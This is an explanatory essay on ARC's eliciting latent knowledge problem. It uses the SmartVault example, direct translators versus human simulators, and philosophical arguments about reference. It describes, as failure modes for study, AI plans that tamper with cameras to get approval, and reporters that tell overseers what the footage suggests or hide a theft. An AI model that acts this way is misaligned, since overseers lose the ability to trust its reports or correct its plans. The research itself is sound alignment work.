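# The reference problem in eliciting latent knowledge: what a human question refers to inside a model that sees the world differently

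## The setting: a predictor, a reporter and two ways to answer a question

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report the facts its predictions depend on, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on making AI systems do what their operators intend, posed it in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts with a hypothetical company that trains a model to forecast what its cameras will show, then carries out whichever plan has the best-looking forecast. Some plans will look good only because they interfere with the cameras. The model's internal state must somehow reflect this interference, or its forecast of the footage would be wrong, and the overseers would like to ask the model about it.

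People have to ask the model questions in human words, which sort the world into diamonds, rooms and thieves. A model trained on video learns whatever internal quantities help it predict video, and nothing guarantees that one of them stands for a diamond. The word "diamond" refers to the stone itself, so checking the model's answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" requires first determining which feature of its internal state tracks that stone. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

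### The SmartVault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators, and the owner can watch the room through a camera. The owner doesn't know how to operate the actuators to stop a sophisticated burglar, so an AI system operates them.

The predictor, the central part of that system, takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and executes one whose forecast rates well.

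Most of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The forecast would then show a diamond on its pedestal, the raters would approve, and the vault would carry out the plan. Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are worth having, but that sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat any set of sensors. They also think an owner who keeps adding cameras to protect the diamond from their own security system is in an unstable position.

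The proposed alternative is to attach a second output to the network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner trains it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault. People can follow everything that happens in these cases, including occasional clumsy attempts at tampering, so they can label the answers with confidence. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a strong AI runs the vault and nobody can follow what it does.

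The report also gives a version closer to real machine learning, in which the predictor is a variational autoencoder. This network represents its prediction of events as a list of numbers, z, and generates footage from z. One component proposes z from the earlier footage and the actions, and another also uses the later footage. Training penalises the gap between the two proposals as well as poor forecasts of the footage. The reporter receives only the question and z, so its answers about the diamond must be based on z.

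### Bayes nets and latent variables

To work out what a reporter might learn, the report supposes that the predictor forecasts by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node is a quantity and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of any full set of values for the nodes.

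A very small net for the vault might have an arrow from "a thief gets in" to "the diamond is in the room", and arrows from both "the diamond is in the room" and "the camera works" to "the screen shows a diamond". Someone watching the screen observes only the last of these nodes. The others are latent variables, which have to be inferred. Inference means fixing the observed nodes at their observed values and computing the probabilities of the rest.

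The report models the human raters as using a Bayes net of their own. They see the footage and the action sequence, infer probabilities for their latent variables, and answer a question from the nodes it concerns. The report acknowledges that neither people nor neural networks really work this way. It keeps the simplification because the goal is a training method that works for any predictor, including one that does inference in a Bayes net.

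### The two world models in symbols

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had described the same situation more abstractly. A world model, or ontology, is the set of things, properties and laws that a person or a model uses to represent the world. He writes the human's world model as W = (S, P, Ω, O).

- S is the set of trajectories. A trajectory s is a whole history of events in human terms, such as which solid objects exist and how they move about.
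- P is a probability distribution over S. It covers how things are likely to start out and also the laws by which they change, so that a history in which a parked car jumps sideways gets very little probability.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, for example videos. A single observation is ω.
- O is a function from S to Ω. It gives the observation that each trajectory would produce.

The AI's world model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). It has the same structure as the person's, but the trajectories in S′ may describe the world in quite different terms, such as atoms, fields, or quantities nobody has named. Ω has no prime because the person and the AI work from the same videos, and it is the only component the two models are certain to share.

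The function Answer takes a question q and a probability distribution over S, and returns an answer in words. The set of all such distributions is Δ(S). Answer works only on the human's trajectories, so it can't use the AI's probabilities over S′ until something converts them into probabilities over S.

The conversion one wants is the intended mapping c, a function from S′ to S that carries each state of the AI's world model to the state of the human's model that truly describes it. With c in hand,

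IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

A direct translator is a reporter that answers a question in three steps. It first computes the AI's probabilities over the AI's own trajectories, given the observation. It then moves each trajectory's probability to the human trajectory that c assigns to it. Finally, it answers the question from the resulting probabilities over human trajectories.

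There is also an indirect mapping, c*, which goes by way of the observations:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

This takes one of the AI's trajectories, works out what footage it would produce, and returns what a person would believe on seeing that footage. The corresponding way to answer is

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

A reporter that computes this is a human simulator. The formula does not contain P′. The AI's world model may have been used to predict ω, but every later step is human inference from ω.

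The weakness of c* is that it depends on s′ only through O′(s′). It therefore gives the same output for any two of the AI's trajectories that would produce the same footage, however different they are otherwise.

### A cat and a hacked camera

Suppose the footage shows a cat in a room. The person and the AI also both have a log of commands sent to the camera, and ω consists of the footage and the log together. In the human's model, two trajectories would produce ω. In REAL, the cat is there and the camera works. In FAKE, there is no cat, and someone has hacked the feed to show one. The AI's model contains counterparts, REAL′ and FAKE′.

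Suppose the person sees nothing remarkable in the log, and P gives REAL 300 times the weight of FAKE. The AI's model represents what the commands in the log do to the camera's memory, so P′ might give FAKE′ 50 times the weight of REAL′.

The intended mapping sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, so the direct translator assigns FAKE a probability of 50/51, about 98%, and answers that there is almost certainly no cat. The human simulator conditions P on ω, assigns REAL a probability of 300/301, about 99.7%, and answers yes. Greater certainty on the AI's side would change nothing, because c*(REAL′) and c*(FAKE′) are the same distribution.

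If the log had been empty and the camera working, both reporters would have answered yes. They agree whenever a person can read the evidence correctly, and the owner trains on those cases, so the owner can't tell from correct answers in training which reporter they have.

A direct translator can be wrong too. If the predictor itself misses the tampering, P′ will favour REAL′ and the translator will repeat the error. IntendedAnswer only puts the predictor's own information into human terms, and it loses some of that information because c maps into a coarser model. For example, an AI might track the bacteria in a patient's lungs where the human model has only the state "sick". Because c maps the whole infection to "sick", what the bacteria do next looks random in the human model.

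### One translation written out

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which c is easy to state. The human's net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a node for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is there.

The translator loops over the positions until it finds the one whose value is "diamond", then sets the human's node to whichever option covers those coordinates. If the coordinates lie on another continent, the node gets the value "out of the country". The node then gives the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" without anyone having to infer it from footage. According to a footnote in the report, a real person's beliefs about diamonds would not fit in a single node, but the principle would be the same with more nodes.

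This case is easy because "diamond" is already one of the values a position can take. A predictor that represented only atoms would need a further rule. A plausible one, from the LessWrong page *ontology identification*, is that diamond is carbon in which each atom has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. If the predictor represented only quantum fields, "carbon atom" would need a rule too. Each step away from human terms adds to what c has to contain.

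### How two ontologies can differ

An ontology mismatch occurs when the human's and the predictor's world models divide the world differently. The report describes several kinds and treats some as more worrying than others.

In the textbook kind of mismatch, the AI models the world at a lower physical level than people do. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the predictor models atoms, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the predictor models vibrating strings. The report works through one such case using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor represents every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they have come to think in terms of objects, such as type D, which has size five and drifts diagonally.

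Each type of object is in fact a particular pattern of cells. Suppose someone asks how probable it is that a D will be at a certain place at a certain time. The intended translator looks up the cell pattern for D and adds up the probability of every cell history in which that pattern occurs at that place and time. The human simulator reduces each history to block counts and reports what a person would conclude from them. The intended translator is clearly the right procedure here. The authors find such examples useful because they are clear, but think this kind of mismatch is unlikely in practice. If one did arise, they would expect the right translation to be relatively easy to pick out.

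A predictor might also use higher-level concepts than the question does. It might make long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without reference to what any individual believes or wants, and still forecast accurately what individuals will say. To answer a question about what one of them believes, the reporter would have to translate from patterns in the population to that person's beliefs, or it could take a shortcut and act as a human simulator.

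Christiano and colleagues worry most, by far, about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's quantities are neither finer nor coarser than human concepts and may not be anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. They suggest that heuristics about how to think might be tangled up with beliefs about the world, or that a model might reason directly over a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin. In 2021, researchers looking inside large language models could recognise some of the structure but could not make sense of a good deal more. Christiano and colleagues allow that such models might mostly use human concepts, in ways nobody had yet found.

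They were equally unsure whether the mismatch accounts for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty in ELK. They think the other large part comes from predictors that run their own learning or planning processes, each of which may hold information that the outer network's reporter misses.

### What would make c the right mapping

The problem is older than ELK. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces its world model and its original goal is no longer well defined in the new one. The term "ontology identification" is associated with a puzzle about an agent meant to maximise diamonds. The agent's designers have no general rule for computing the number of diamonds in the world from an arbitrary program that predicts webcam data.

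In the formalism above, c is defined by description, as the mapping from each of the AI's states to the human state that truly describes it. This leaves open what makes c, rather than some other mapping, the right one. Many functions map S′ to S, and some of them agree with c on every case that anyone has checked but differ from it elsewhere.

Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, or even why one should expect such functions to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net both predict well because each has some real correspondence with the world, and that direct translation combines the two correspondences, going from the predictor's net to the world and from the world to the human's net. This is a natural picture, but it explains one correspondence by appeal to two others and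 leaves unexplained what it takes for a node in a network to correspond to a diamond. The report does without such an explanation by keeping to cases where the right answer is beyond dispute.

Honesty is a separate matter. A model that conceals a theft by answering "yes, the diamond is there" has translated the question correctly but outputs a different answer. A human simulator can give a wrong answer without concealing anything, because training has tied the words "the diamond is in the room" to the quantity "a person watching this footage would believe that the diamond is in the room", which it reports accurately. Making it more truthful in its own terms would not change it, because the words would still stand for the wrong quantity.

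## Why correct answers do not settle what the words refer to

Reporters other than the direct translator and the human simulator would also get every training answer right. A small example shows how many there can be, even when the predictor is very simple.

### Two latents and four rules

Suppose the predictor has only two latent variables. One, d, is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 when it isn't. The other, k, is 1 when someone is feeding the camera a fake picture of the diamond and 0 otherwise. The video shows a diamond whenever at least one of them is 1. The owner trains a reporter to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the values of d and k, and in training k is always 0.

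This predictor is about as favourable as the owner could hope for. One of its latents represents exactly what the question is about, so there is no ontology mismatch and the reporter only has to pick out d.

Training includes two situations, one with the diamond and one without, both with an honest camera. That leaves the two situations in which k is 1. A reporter could answer yes or no in each of them, so four rules fit all the training answers:

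| d | k | Video shows a diamond | Rule "d" | Rule "d or k" | Rule "d and not k" | Rule "exactly one of d and k" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The rule "d" is the direct translator. The rule "d or k" is the human simulator, because it matches the video in every row and so gives the answer of a person who trusts the footage. The rule "d and not k" raises a false alarm when someone fakes the feed while the diamond is still there, but it never answers yes for an empty vault, so an owner could accept it. The rule "exactly one of d and k" is wrong in both rows that training left out.

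If there are n ways to fake the feed, each with its own latent that is always 0 in training, there are 2^(n+1) possible situations. Training still covers two of them, so 2^(2^(n+1) − 2) rules fit the training data. That is 4 rules for n = 1, 64 for n = 2, 16,384 for n = 3, and a 616-digit number for n = 10.

These counts are not probabilities, because gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a neural network, doesn't choose among the rules at random and may never find most of them. Any finite set of examples also fits many rules, yet people still learn from examples, partly because they usually discover their wrong guesses later. The owner of the vault is in a worse position. Someone watching the video would produce the labels by the rule "d or k", so it is far from an arbitrary rival to "d". The two rules also differ only when the vault is empty and the feed is fake, which is when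 the owner can't tell that the answer is wrong.

### Honest translators with the wrong dictionary

The Alignment Forum essay *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* restates the problem in terms of mathematical logic. It starts from the logician's notion of a model of a set of sentences, which is an interpretation under which they are all true. A model consists of a collection of objects, called the domain, and a dictionary that specifies which object each name stands for and which objects each predicate applies to.

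The teacher's answers are a set of sentences, Γ, in a tidied-up English. The predictor's network is the domain, and the reporter supplies a dictionary that pairs words with parts of the network. Training amounts to a search for a dictionary that makes the sentences in Γ true. The author simplifies by treating the network as if it held neat propositions, but doesn't think the argument depends on this.

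The essay generously assumes that training produces only honest translators, which never change a truth value they get from the predictor. This still leaves open which of the predictor's concepts each human word refers to. Someone training a system to translate French into English can use sentence pairs that speakers of both languages have approved. But in ELK all the feedback comes from the teacher, and nothing on the predictor's side corrects a reporter that misreads it.

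The author calls unintended interpretations that make the teacher's sentences true "scrambled models". One such model might pair "diamond" with the predictor's representation of eggs, with the other entries adjusted to fit. Scrambled models rely on chance correlations, or on parts of the predictor's world model that happen to have the same form. The author expects them to be more common the larger the predictor is relative to Γ. Training will favour a scrambled model if it makes more of the teacher's sentences true than the intended model does, which can happen when the teacher has made mistakes.

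Scrambled models can also pass some tests on new questions. An interpretation that makes every sentence in Γ true also makes true everything that follows logically from those sentences. An owner who tests the reporter only on such consequences therefore learns nothing about whether its dictionary is the intended one.

#### Dictionaries made to order

A reporter might even make up a new dictionary for each question. The essay calls this kind of reporter a "Gödelizer", after the logician Kurt Gödel. It first works out what the teacher would answer, then finds an interpretation of the network that makes that answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of first-order sentences, which are built from elements such as names, predicates, "and", "not" and "all", has an interpretation that makes every sentence in the set true. Logicians have since devised many procedures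 for constructing such interpretations.

In the two-latent example, suppose d is 0 and k is 1. The teacher would see a diamond on the screen and answer yes. The Gödelizer searches the network for something with the value 1, finds k, and assigns "the diamond is in the vault" to k. If d is 1 and k is 0 in the next case, it assigns the same words to d. Each answer correctly reports something in the network, but together the answers follow the rule "d or k".

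The author acknowledges that this sounds contrived, since a reporter that already has the teacher's answer gains nothing by constructing a dictionary for it. The author suggests that training might learn to generate suitable dictionaries without explicitly modelling the teacher, but leaves this as a question for research. Even if no network learns such a procedure, the Gödelizer is a useful counterexample to the idea that rewarding true reports is enough. Being true under some interpretation is a very weak condition, and the owner needs answers that are true under the intended one.

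The author calls the task of finding that interpretation "blind translation". The translator has the network and the vocabulary and grammar of the human language, and must work out which words go with which parts of the network. Archaeologists faced a similar task with Egyptian hieroglyphs before they had the Rosetta Stone. More facts about the vault would not directly help. According to the essay, a reporter that found out the truth about the vault for itself would be closer to an automated scientist than to a translator. It might well disagree with the predictor, and then it would no longer report what the predictor had inferred.

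Logicians often speak of an intended interpretation without explaining what makes it the intended one. The essay suggests that part of the explanation may lie in the history of the predictor's internal terms. This idea depends on a particular view of reference. Philosophers had already given several arguments that ordinary evidence cannot supply the explanation.

### Quine's linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at its present stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but would first have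 to translate "the same", and could translate it in a way that fits any of the three translations of "gavagai".

The argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence for a translation is what speakers say, and what they assent to, in observable circumstances.
2. Rival translations fit all the evidence of this kind that there could ever be, while assigning different referents to the same word.
3. There is no further fact about meaning for a translation to get right or wrong.
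4. So there is no fact about which of the rival translations is correct.

The reporter's training data resemble the linguist's evidence because both consist of sentences that people accept or reject in circumstances they can observe. Without the third premise, though, the argument would show only that we can't tell which translation is correct. In ELK, the predictor's network is an obvious place to look for a further fact, because researchers can inspect every number in it, whereas Quine's linguist can observe only behaviour. It is disputed whether the contents of the network can provide that fact.

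In another respect, the overseers are worse off than the linguist, who can at least see the rabbit. *ELK Thought Dump*, a set of notes relating ELK to ideas in philosophy, describes semantics as ELK's central problem. It discusses the "radical interpreter", a hypothetical being who doesn't yet understand a language but has all the information needed to work out what it means. It argues that if truth is a correspondence between beliefs and the world, this being would need to know every physical fact the language could be about. The vault's owner lacks those facts when the tampering is subtle.

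The author also doubts that the idea of such a being is clear. Its knowledge would have to come in some format, and choosing a format already involves assumptions about what the world is made of. The author prefers to imagine two ordinary agents, Alice and Bob. Alice can judge whether Bob's beliefs are true only by comparing them with her own, and she may be mistaken. The people who label the reporter's answers are in much the same position as Alice.

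### Putnam's two arguments

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even the complete set of true sentences would not fix what their words refer to. Iseda (1997) points out in *Putnam's model theoretic argument* that Putnam gave several versions of this argument. The simplest uses a permutation, or reshuffling, of the objects in the world. In an example on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, the word "cat" then applies to "cats*", which might be cherries.

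Suppose the diamond is in the vault and an egg is in the kitchen. Now suppose we reinterpret the words so that "diamond" refers to the egg, "egg" refers to the diamond, and "is in" holds between the egg and the vault, and between the diamond and the kitchen. "The diamond is in the vault" is still true, and "the egg is in the vault" is still false. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, provided we reinterpret the rest of the vocabulary to match.

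Written out, the argument is:

1. For any interpretation and any permutation of the objects, there is a second interpretation that makes exactly the same sentences true.
2. The constraints on interpretation concern only which whole sentences are true.
3. So if the first interpretation meets the constraints, the second does too.
4. So the constraints don't fix what the individual words refer to.

A reporter that applied the reshuffled dictionary consistently would still answer "no" once a thief had taken the diamond, because the two interpretations agree about every sentence in every situation. An owner who only wants correct answers doesn't need to rule it out. The dangerous interpretations agree with the intended one in training but then disagree with it about whole sentences, as "d or k" does when the vault is empty. ELK therefore needs an interpretation that still gives the right answers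 in cases nobody can check, which is a weaker requirement than a unique referent for each word.

Putnam's other argument concerns interpretations of this more troublesome kind. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) directs it against metaphysical realism, which holds that a theory might be false even if scientists could never have reason to revise it. He considers an ideal theory, one that agrees with every observation and would be rational to accept in the long run.

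1. The ideal theory is consistent, so by the completeness theorem it has a model.
2. We can adjust this model so that the terms for observable things stand for those very things, and the observational words apply to them correctly.
3. The adjusted model then meets every constraint that observation and theory impose.
4. Nothing else makes an interpretation the intended one.
5. So the adjusted model is an intended interpretation, and the theory is true under it, however things stand with what nobody observes.

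The completeness theorem provides a model, but that model might consist of numbers and have nothing to do with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* describes the extra step, which uses a related theorem to turn this model into one whose objects are the things in the world. A Gödelizer does much the same, with the predictor's network in place of the world and the teacher's answers in place of the ideal theory.

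Putnam also applied the argument to psychologists' picture of the brain as a computer that works in an inner language. Suppose the brain's understanding of this language is just a program for using it. The program refers only to what is inside the computer, so it is unclear how a predicate of the inner language could come to apply to cats. Nearly the same question arises for a predictor's latents.

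Putnam took the result as a reason to give up metaphysical realism, not as proof that nobody can talk about cats. In *Models and Reality* he chose verificationism, which explains our understanding of a sentence by what would verify it. This is awkward for the vault's owner, because if verifying "the diamond is in the vault" means checking the footage, the human simulator is correct by definition. One could require a more thorough check, such as by someone standing in the room, but nobody makes that check in the cases that matter.

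An obvious objection to Putnam is that causes fix reference. We use the word "diamond" because of our dealings with diamonds, not eggs. According to PhilPapers, Putnam always replied that this was "just more theory". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his argument, causality is one more relation, and the word for it can be reinterpreted like any other. In ELK, this would be like adding the sentence "the word 'diamond' refers to what causes people to say 'diamond'" to the training data, which would give a scrambled model one more sentence to make true.

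But a designer can also constrain the search directly, for example by allowing the reporter to use only certain parts of the network. Such a constraint isn't a sentence, so reinterpreting words doesn't get around it. Putnam allowed that a theory might explain how something other than a choice of models specifies interpretations, and he thought this was the right line to pursue. The premise to dispute is therefore the fourth, that nothing beyond observation and theory makes an interpretation the intended one, and anyone who rejects it needs to explain what else does.

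### Newman's objection to Russell

Perhaps the right dictionary is the one that preserves the structure of the human's world model, meaning the pattern of relations in it. The mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for this idea long before Putnam. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the parts of the world we don't perceive. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman replied that knowing only their structure would amount to knowing almost nothing about them.

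Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds in one system exactly when the corresponding relation holds in the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though an ink line is nothing like knowing someone.

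His argument can be put in three steps:

1. If we know only the structure of the world, then all we know is that some relation or other gives the world a certain structure, W.
2. Any collection with the right number of members has some relation on it with structure W.
3. So all we know about the world is how many things are in it.

The same problem arises for a reporter required only to preserve structure. The human's model in the vault example has four states, one for each combination of d and k. If the predictor also has four internal states, there are 24 ways to match the two sets one to one. Each matching maps every relation in the human's model to some relation among the predictor's states, so all 24 preserve structure. A recent triviality result about causal abstraction, a method for matching networks to algorithms, has a similar form.

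Newman thought that counting only real relations would not pick out the right one. This restriction would exclude "fictitious" relations, which are nothing more than lists of the things they hold between. But he argued that once the things have names, we can always find a relation that isn't a bare list and still has the required structure, such as "denoted by letters of different alphabets". A defender then has to say that the right relation is important as well as real, and Newman saw no way to rank relations by importance when all we know about them is which things they connect. He concluded that we must be directly acquainted with at least one relation, and suggested something like causal proximity, which holds between neighbouring or overlapping events.

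A reporter that answered from a look-up table of network states would be using a fictitious relation in this sense. A designer can ban look-up tables, but Newman's point about alphabets suggests that many other wrong rules would remain that can be stated briefly.

### What more data and simplicity would remove

The most common response to this problem is to add more examples and prefer simple reporters, which will remove many of the surplus interpretations. As *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* acknowledges, chance correlations tend to break down as examples accumulate, and few things in the physical world have exactly the same form. In the example with three kinds of fakery, each correct label for a new situation halves the number of rules that fit, so the first reduces 16,384 to 8,192. All 14 missing situations would have to be labelled before "d" was the only rule that fit.

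People can supply some of these labels, but only for tampering they can detect. Suppose one kind of tampering, j, is clumsy enough that people can see past it to the pedestal, and another, k, is undetectable. If training includes neither, 64 rules fit the data. Adding correctly labelled cases of j reduces that to 16, which no longer include "d or j" but still include "d or k".

Collecting more cases in the same way will never remove this ambiguity, because a human simulator gives the answer the labeller would give and so fits any number of that labeller's examples. The direct translator fits only as long as every label is correct. If the labeller sees an empty vault undetectably faked to look full and answers yes, the data rule out "d" but remain consistent with "d or k". *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the related point that even a flawless set of answers would give the AI no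 reason to prefer telling the truth over telling questioners what they believe.

The owner could do better by staging a fake and labelling the case "no", since they would know that the vault is empty. This rules out "d or k" as it stands, but not a reporter that predicts what a person who knew about the staged fakes would say. That reporter goes wrong only on fakes that nobody staged.

A preference for simplicity counts against a different set of rivals: look-up tables, scrambled models that need long lists of exceptions, and the two-step Gödelizer. The Gödelizer contains a human simulator plus a search for a dictionary that never changes the answer. Dropping the search would make the reporter shorter, but it would still be a human simulator.

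Whether simplicity favours the right rule depends on which latents the predictor happens to have. In the two-latent example it seems to, because "d" uses one latent and the other rules use two. But a predictor could instead store k and a quantity u, which is 1 when exactly one of d and k is 1. It would lose no information, since d is 1 when exactly one of u and k is 1. The only single-latent rule that fits training would then be "u", which is wrong in both situations that training left out, and direct translation would need two latents. Nobody would design a predictor this way, but a messy ontology mismatch could produce something like it.

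The human simulator may take little computation in any case. In this example, the predictor has to compute "d or k" to forecast the video, so a reporter could read the answer off the forecast. To simulate a real person, the reporter would also need a procedure for interpreting footage as people do. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour may already contain one, which the reporter could use. The essay calls such a reporter a "second-hand simulator" but doesn't regard it as the fundamental difficulty, since not every predictor models people. One could also penalise reporters that rely on a small part of the network. According to the essay, this could fail if the predictor's model of people is spread across the network, or if the reporter processes the rest of the network to no purpose.

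The Alignment Research Center (ARC) met a similar difficulty when it invited proposals for solving ELK. Some entrants wanted to penalise any reporter that could easily be adapted to many different predictors, as a human simulator probably could. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how training could then produce an obfuscated human simulator, which would be hard to adapt and yet simpler than a direct translator. This claim is about what could happen with some possible predictor, so it leaves open how often simplicity would favour the wrong reporter in practice.

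## The view that clear cases are enough

ARC responds to these arguments by postponing the question they raise. Christiano and colleagues take the diamond to be a real thing in the world, and they judge a training method by whether it gives wrong answers about the diamond in cases nobody would dispute. People who know that a thief has taken the diamond can agree that "the diamond is in the vault" is false without settling Putnam's argument. As long as every known method fails in some such case, researchers can make progress without a theory of reference.

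### A game of counterexamples

The work proceeds as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a possible world where that training would produce a bad reporter. The breaker's description includes how the predictor works internally. The builder can reply that this world is inconsistent or that training would find the right reporter in it. The breaker doesn't have to show that the world is likely, because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case.

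To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the right answer. A wrong answer usually counts as unambiguously wrong if the question is about something concrete and the case is a central example of its kind. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off is a central example of robbery, but someone replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years is not. People don't have to understand how the robbery happened, only what it means for the diamond to be gone.

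This position is stronger than it may look, because the breaker invents the world and can stipulate where the diamond is instead of inferring it from evidence. The vault's owner has to infer the location from footage, and Quine's linguist and Putnam's ideal theorist also work from evidence.

There were many clear failures in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its prizes and awarded $274,000, but could still sort the main families of proposals by the counterexamples to them. A method can succeed in any number of clear cases and still not always work, but one clear failure is enough to reject it. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and say that a method with no clear failures would be a very promising step, even if they weren't sure whether some of its answers were mistakes.

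### When a model counts as knowing better

Christiano and colleagues' formal goal is a model that never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. They have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect to have one until someone solves the problem. Until then, they say, people must make the final judgement about what a model knows. They do give informal criteria, and they regard clearly meeting all of them as strong evidence of knowledge.

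Suppose a model M receives an input x and a question Q about some thing Z. It answers A, although A′ would be better. The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, which for a predictor measures how badly it forecasts the footage. The criteria fall into three groups:

| What it concerns | Criterion | In the vault |
|---|---|---|
| The referent Z | Q is unambiguously about Z, both on x and in the relevant training examples | The question is about a stone |
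| The referent Z | A and A′ are very different answers | "Yes" and "no" |
| The referent Z | Z has observable effects, which people roughly understand | A diamond in the room normally shows up on camera |
| The model's language | M understands everything relevant about how people use the words, and would answer correctly where people can judge Z, if that lowered its loss | M can predict what people would say about imaginary thefts |
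| The model's computation | The best output for M to give depends on Z | What the camera shows depends on what is in the room |
| The model's computation | Some feature of the computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation lowers the loss | Some internal quantity tracks the diamond and improves the forecast |
| The model's computation | On x, that same feature makes M's output do much better in the real world than it would if A were the better answer | The forecast would have failed if the reporter's answer had been right |

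The paper doesn't claim that these conditions are necessary for knowledge. It also allows that, even in a case that meets all of them, someone might still argue that M didn't really know.

A breaker can stipulate that a case meets the conditions on the referent and on language. The conditions on computation are harder to apply. In the earlier example with two latents, d for the diamond and k for a fake feed, the quantity "d or k" matches the diamond's presence perfectly throughout training. Only the word "robustly" excludes it, and someone has to specify the other situations in which the correlation must hold. A breaker can list them, but a researcher with a real network would need to know where the diamond was in situations that nobody can check.

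Suppose that, in the same example, the vault is empty and the feed is fake, so d is 0 and k is 1. The predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on the screen. The screen would have looked the same if the diamond had been there, so the forecast would have been just as accurate. This case therefore fails the last condition in the table for the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" It meets that condition for "Is the feed fake?", since a genuine feed from the empty vault would have shown no diamond.

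This doesn't prove that the predictor lacks knowledge of the diamond, and in a more complex world a missing diamond would leave other traces. But the clearest evidence of hidden knowledge concerns the tampering. Knowing about the tampering may be all the owner needs, because Christiano and colleagues think people could avoid bad plans if they could learn whether the video shows what is happening.

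### A translation that goes through the world

Christiano and colleagues have no definition of the intended mapping c, only their picture of two correspondences that meet in the world. To put the picture in symbols, let R be the set of states of the real world, f the function from the predictor's states to R, and g the function from R to the human's states. Then

c(s′) = g(f(s′)).

A designer can specify the indirect mapping c* much more easily than c, partly because the middle step in c* is a video, which a programmer can store in a file. The middle step in c is the world itself, and nobody can describe a state of the world without already using some world model.

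The formula for c also gives ARC a partial answer to Putnam. Let σ be any reshuffling of the states in R, and σ⁻¹ the reshuffling that undoes it. If we replace f(s′) with σ(f(s′)) and make g undo the reshuffling first, the result is g(σ⁻¹(σ(f(s′)))), which equals g(f(s′)). The translation is unchanged, so f and g only have to agree on the reshuffling. If they use different ones, though, c changes and the answers can be wrong, and the formula gives no way to detect this.

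Christiano and colleagues think a better philosophical understanding of how the two models correspond to the world might be one route to solving ELK, but they aren't sure it is necessary. They plan to start with cases where the right translation is obvious, such as the Game of Life example. If they could solve ELK in those cases, they would look for a new kind of counterexample, where even the right behaviour for the reporter was unclear.

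### Chairs, miasma, strawberries and neurons

Christiano and colleagues think ELK research should mostly ignore borderline cases, but they work through several to explain what they want. Their verdicts on these cases amount to an informal theory of what words should refer to.

In one example, an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, while people think of solid objects that last. If someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the AI should answer yes, because people use "it is the same chair" to explain why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05.

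Suppose someone secretly removes the chair at 7:05 and puts a lookalike in its place. It would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If someone instead replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people might disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but the explanation that nothing has happened to it would still be plainly wrong. ARC cares more about getting this explanation right than about the word "same".

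In another case, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers can explain such outbreaks only by miasma, the AI should say that miasma was present. If a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should say that miasma was not the cause, even though the overseers would see the same pattern of illness.

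The first of these answers is odd, because there is no bad air of the kind the overseers have in mind. They can learn from it that this outbreak has the usual cause, but it may also encourage their other false beliefs about miasma. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept a case like this as a counterexample to a method. They regard it as a problem for philosophy, which has a literature on terms from failed theories, such as "phlogiston".

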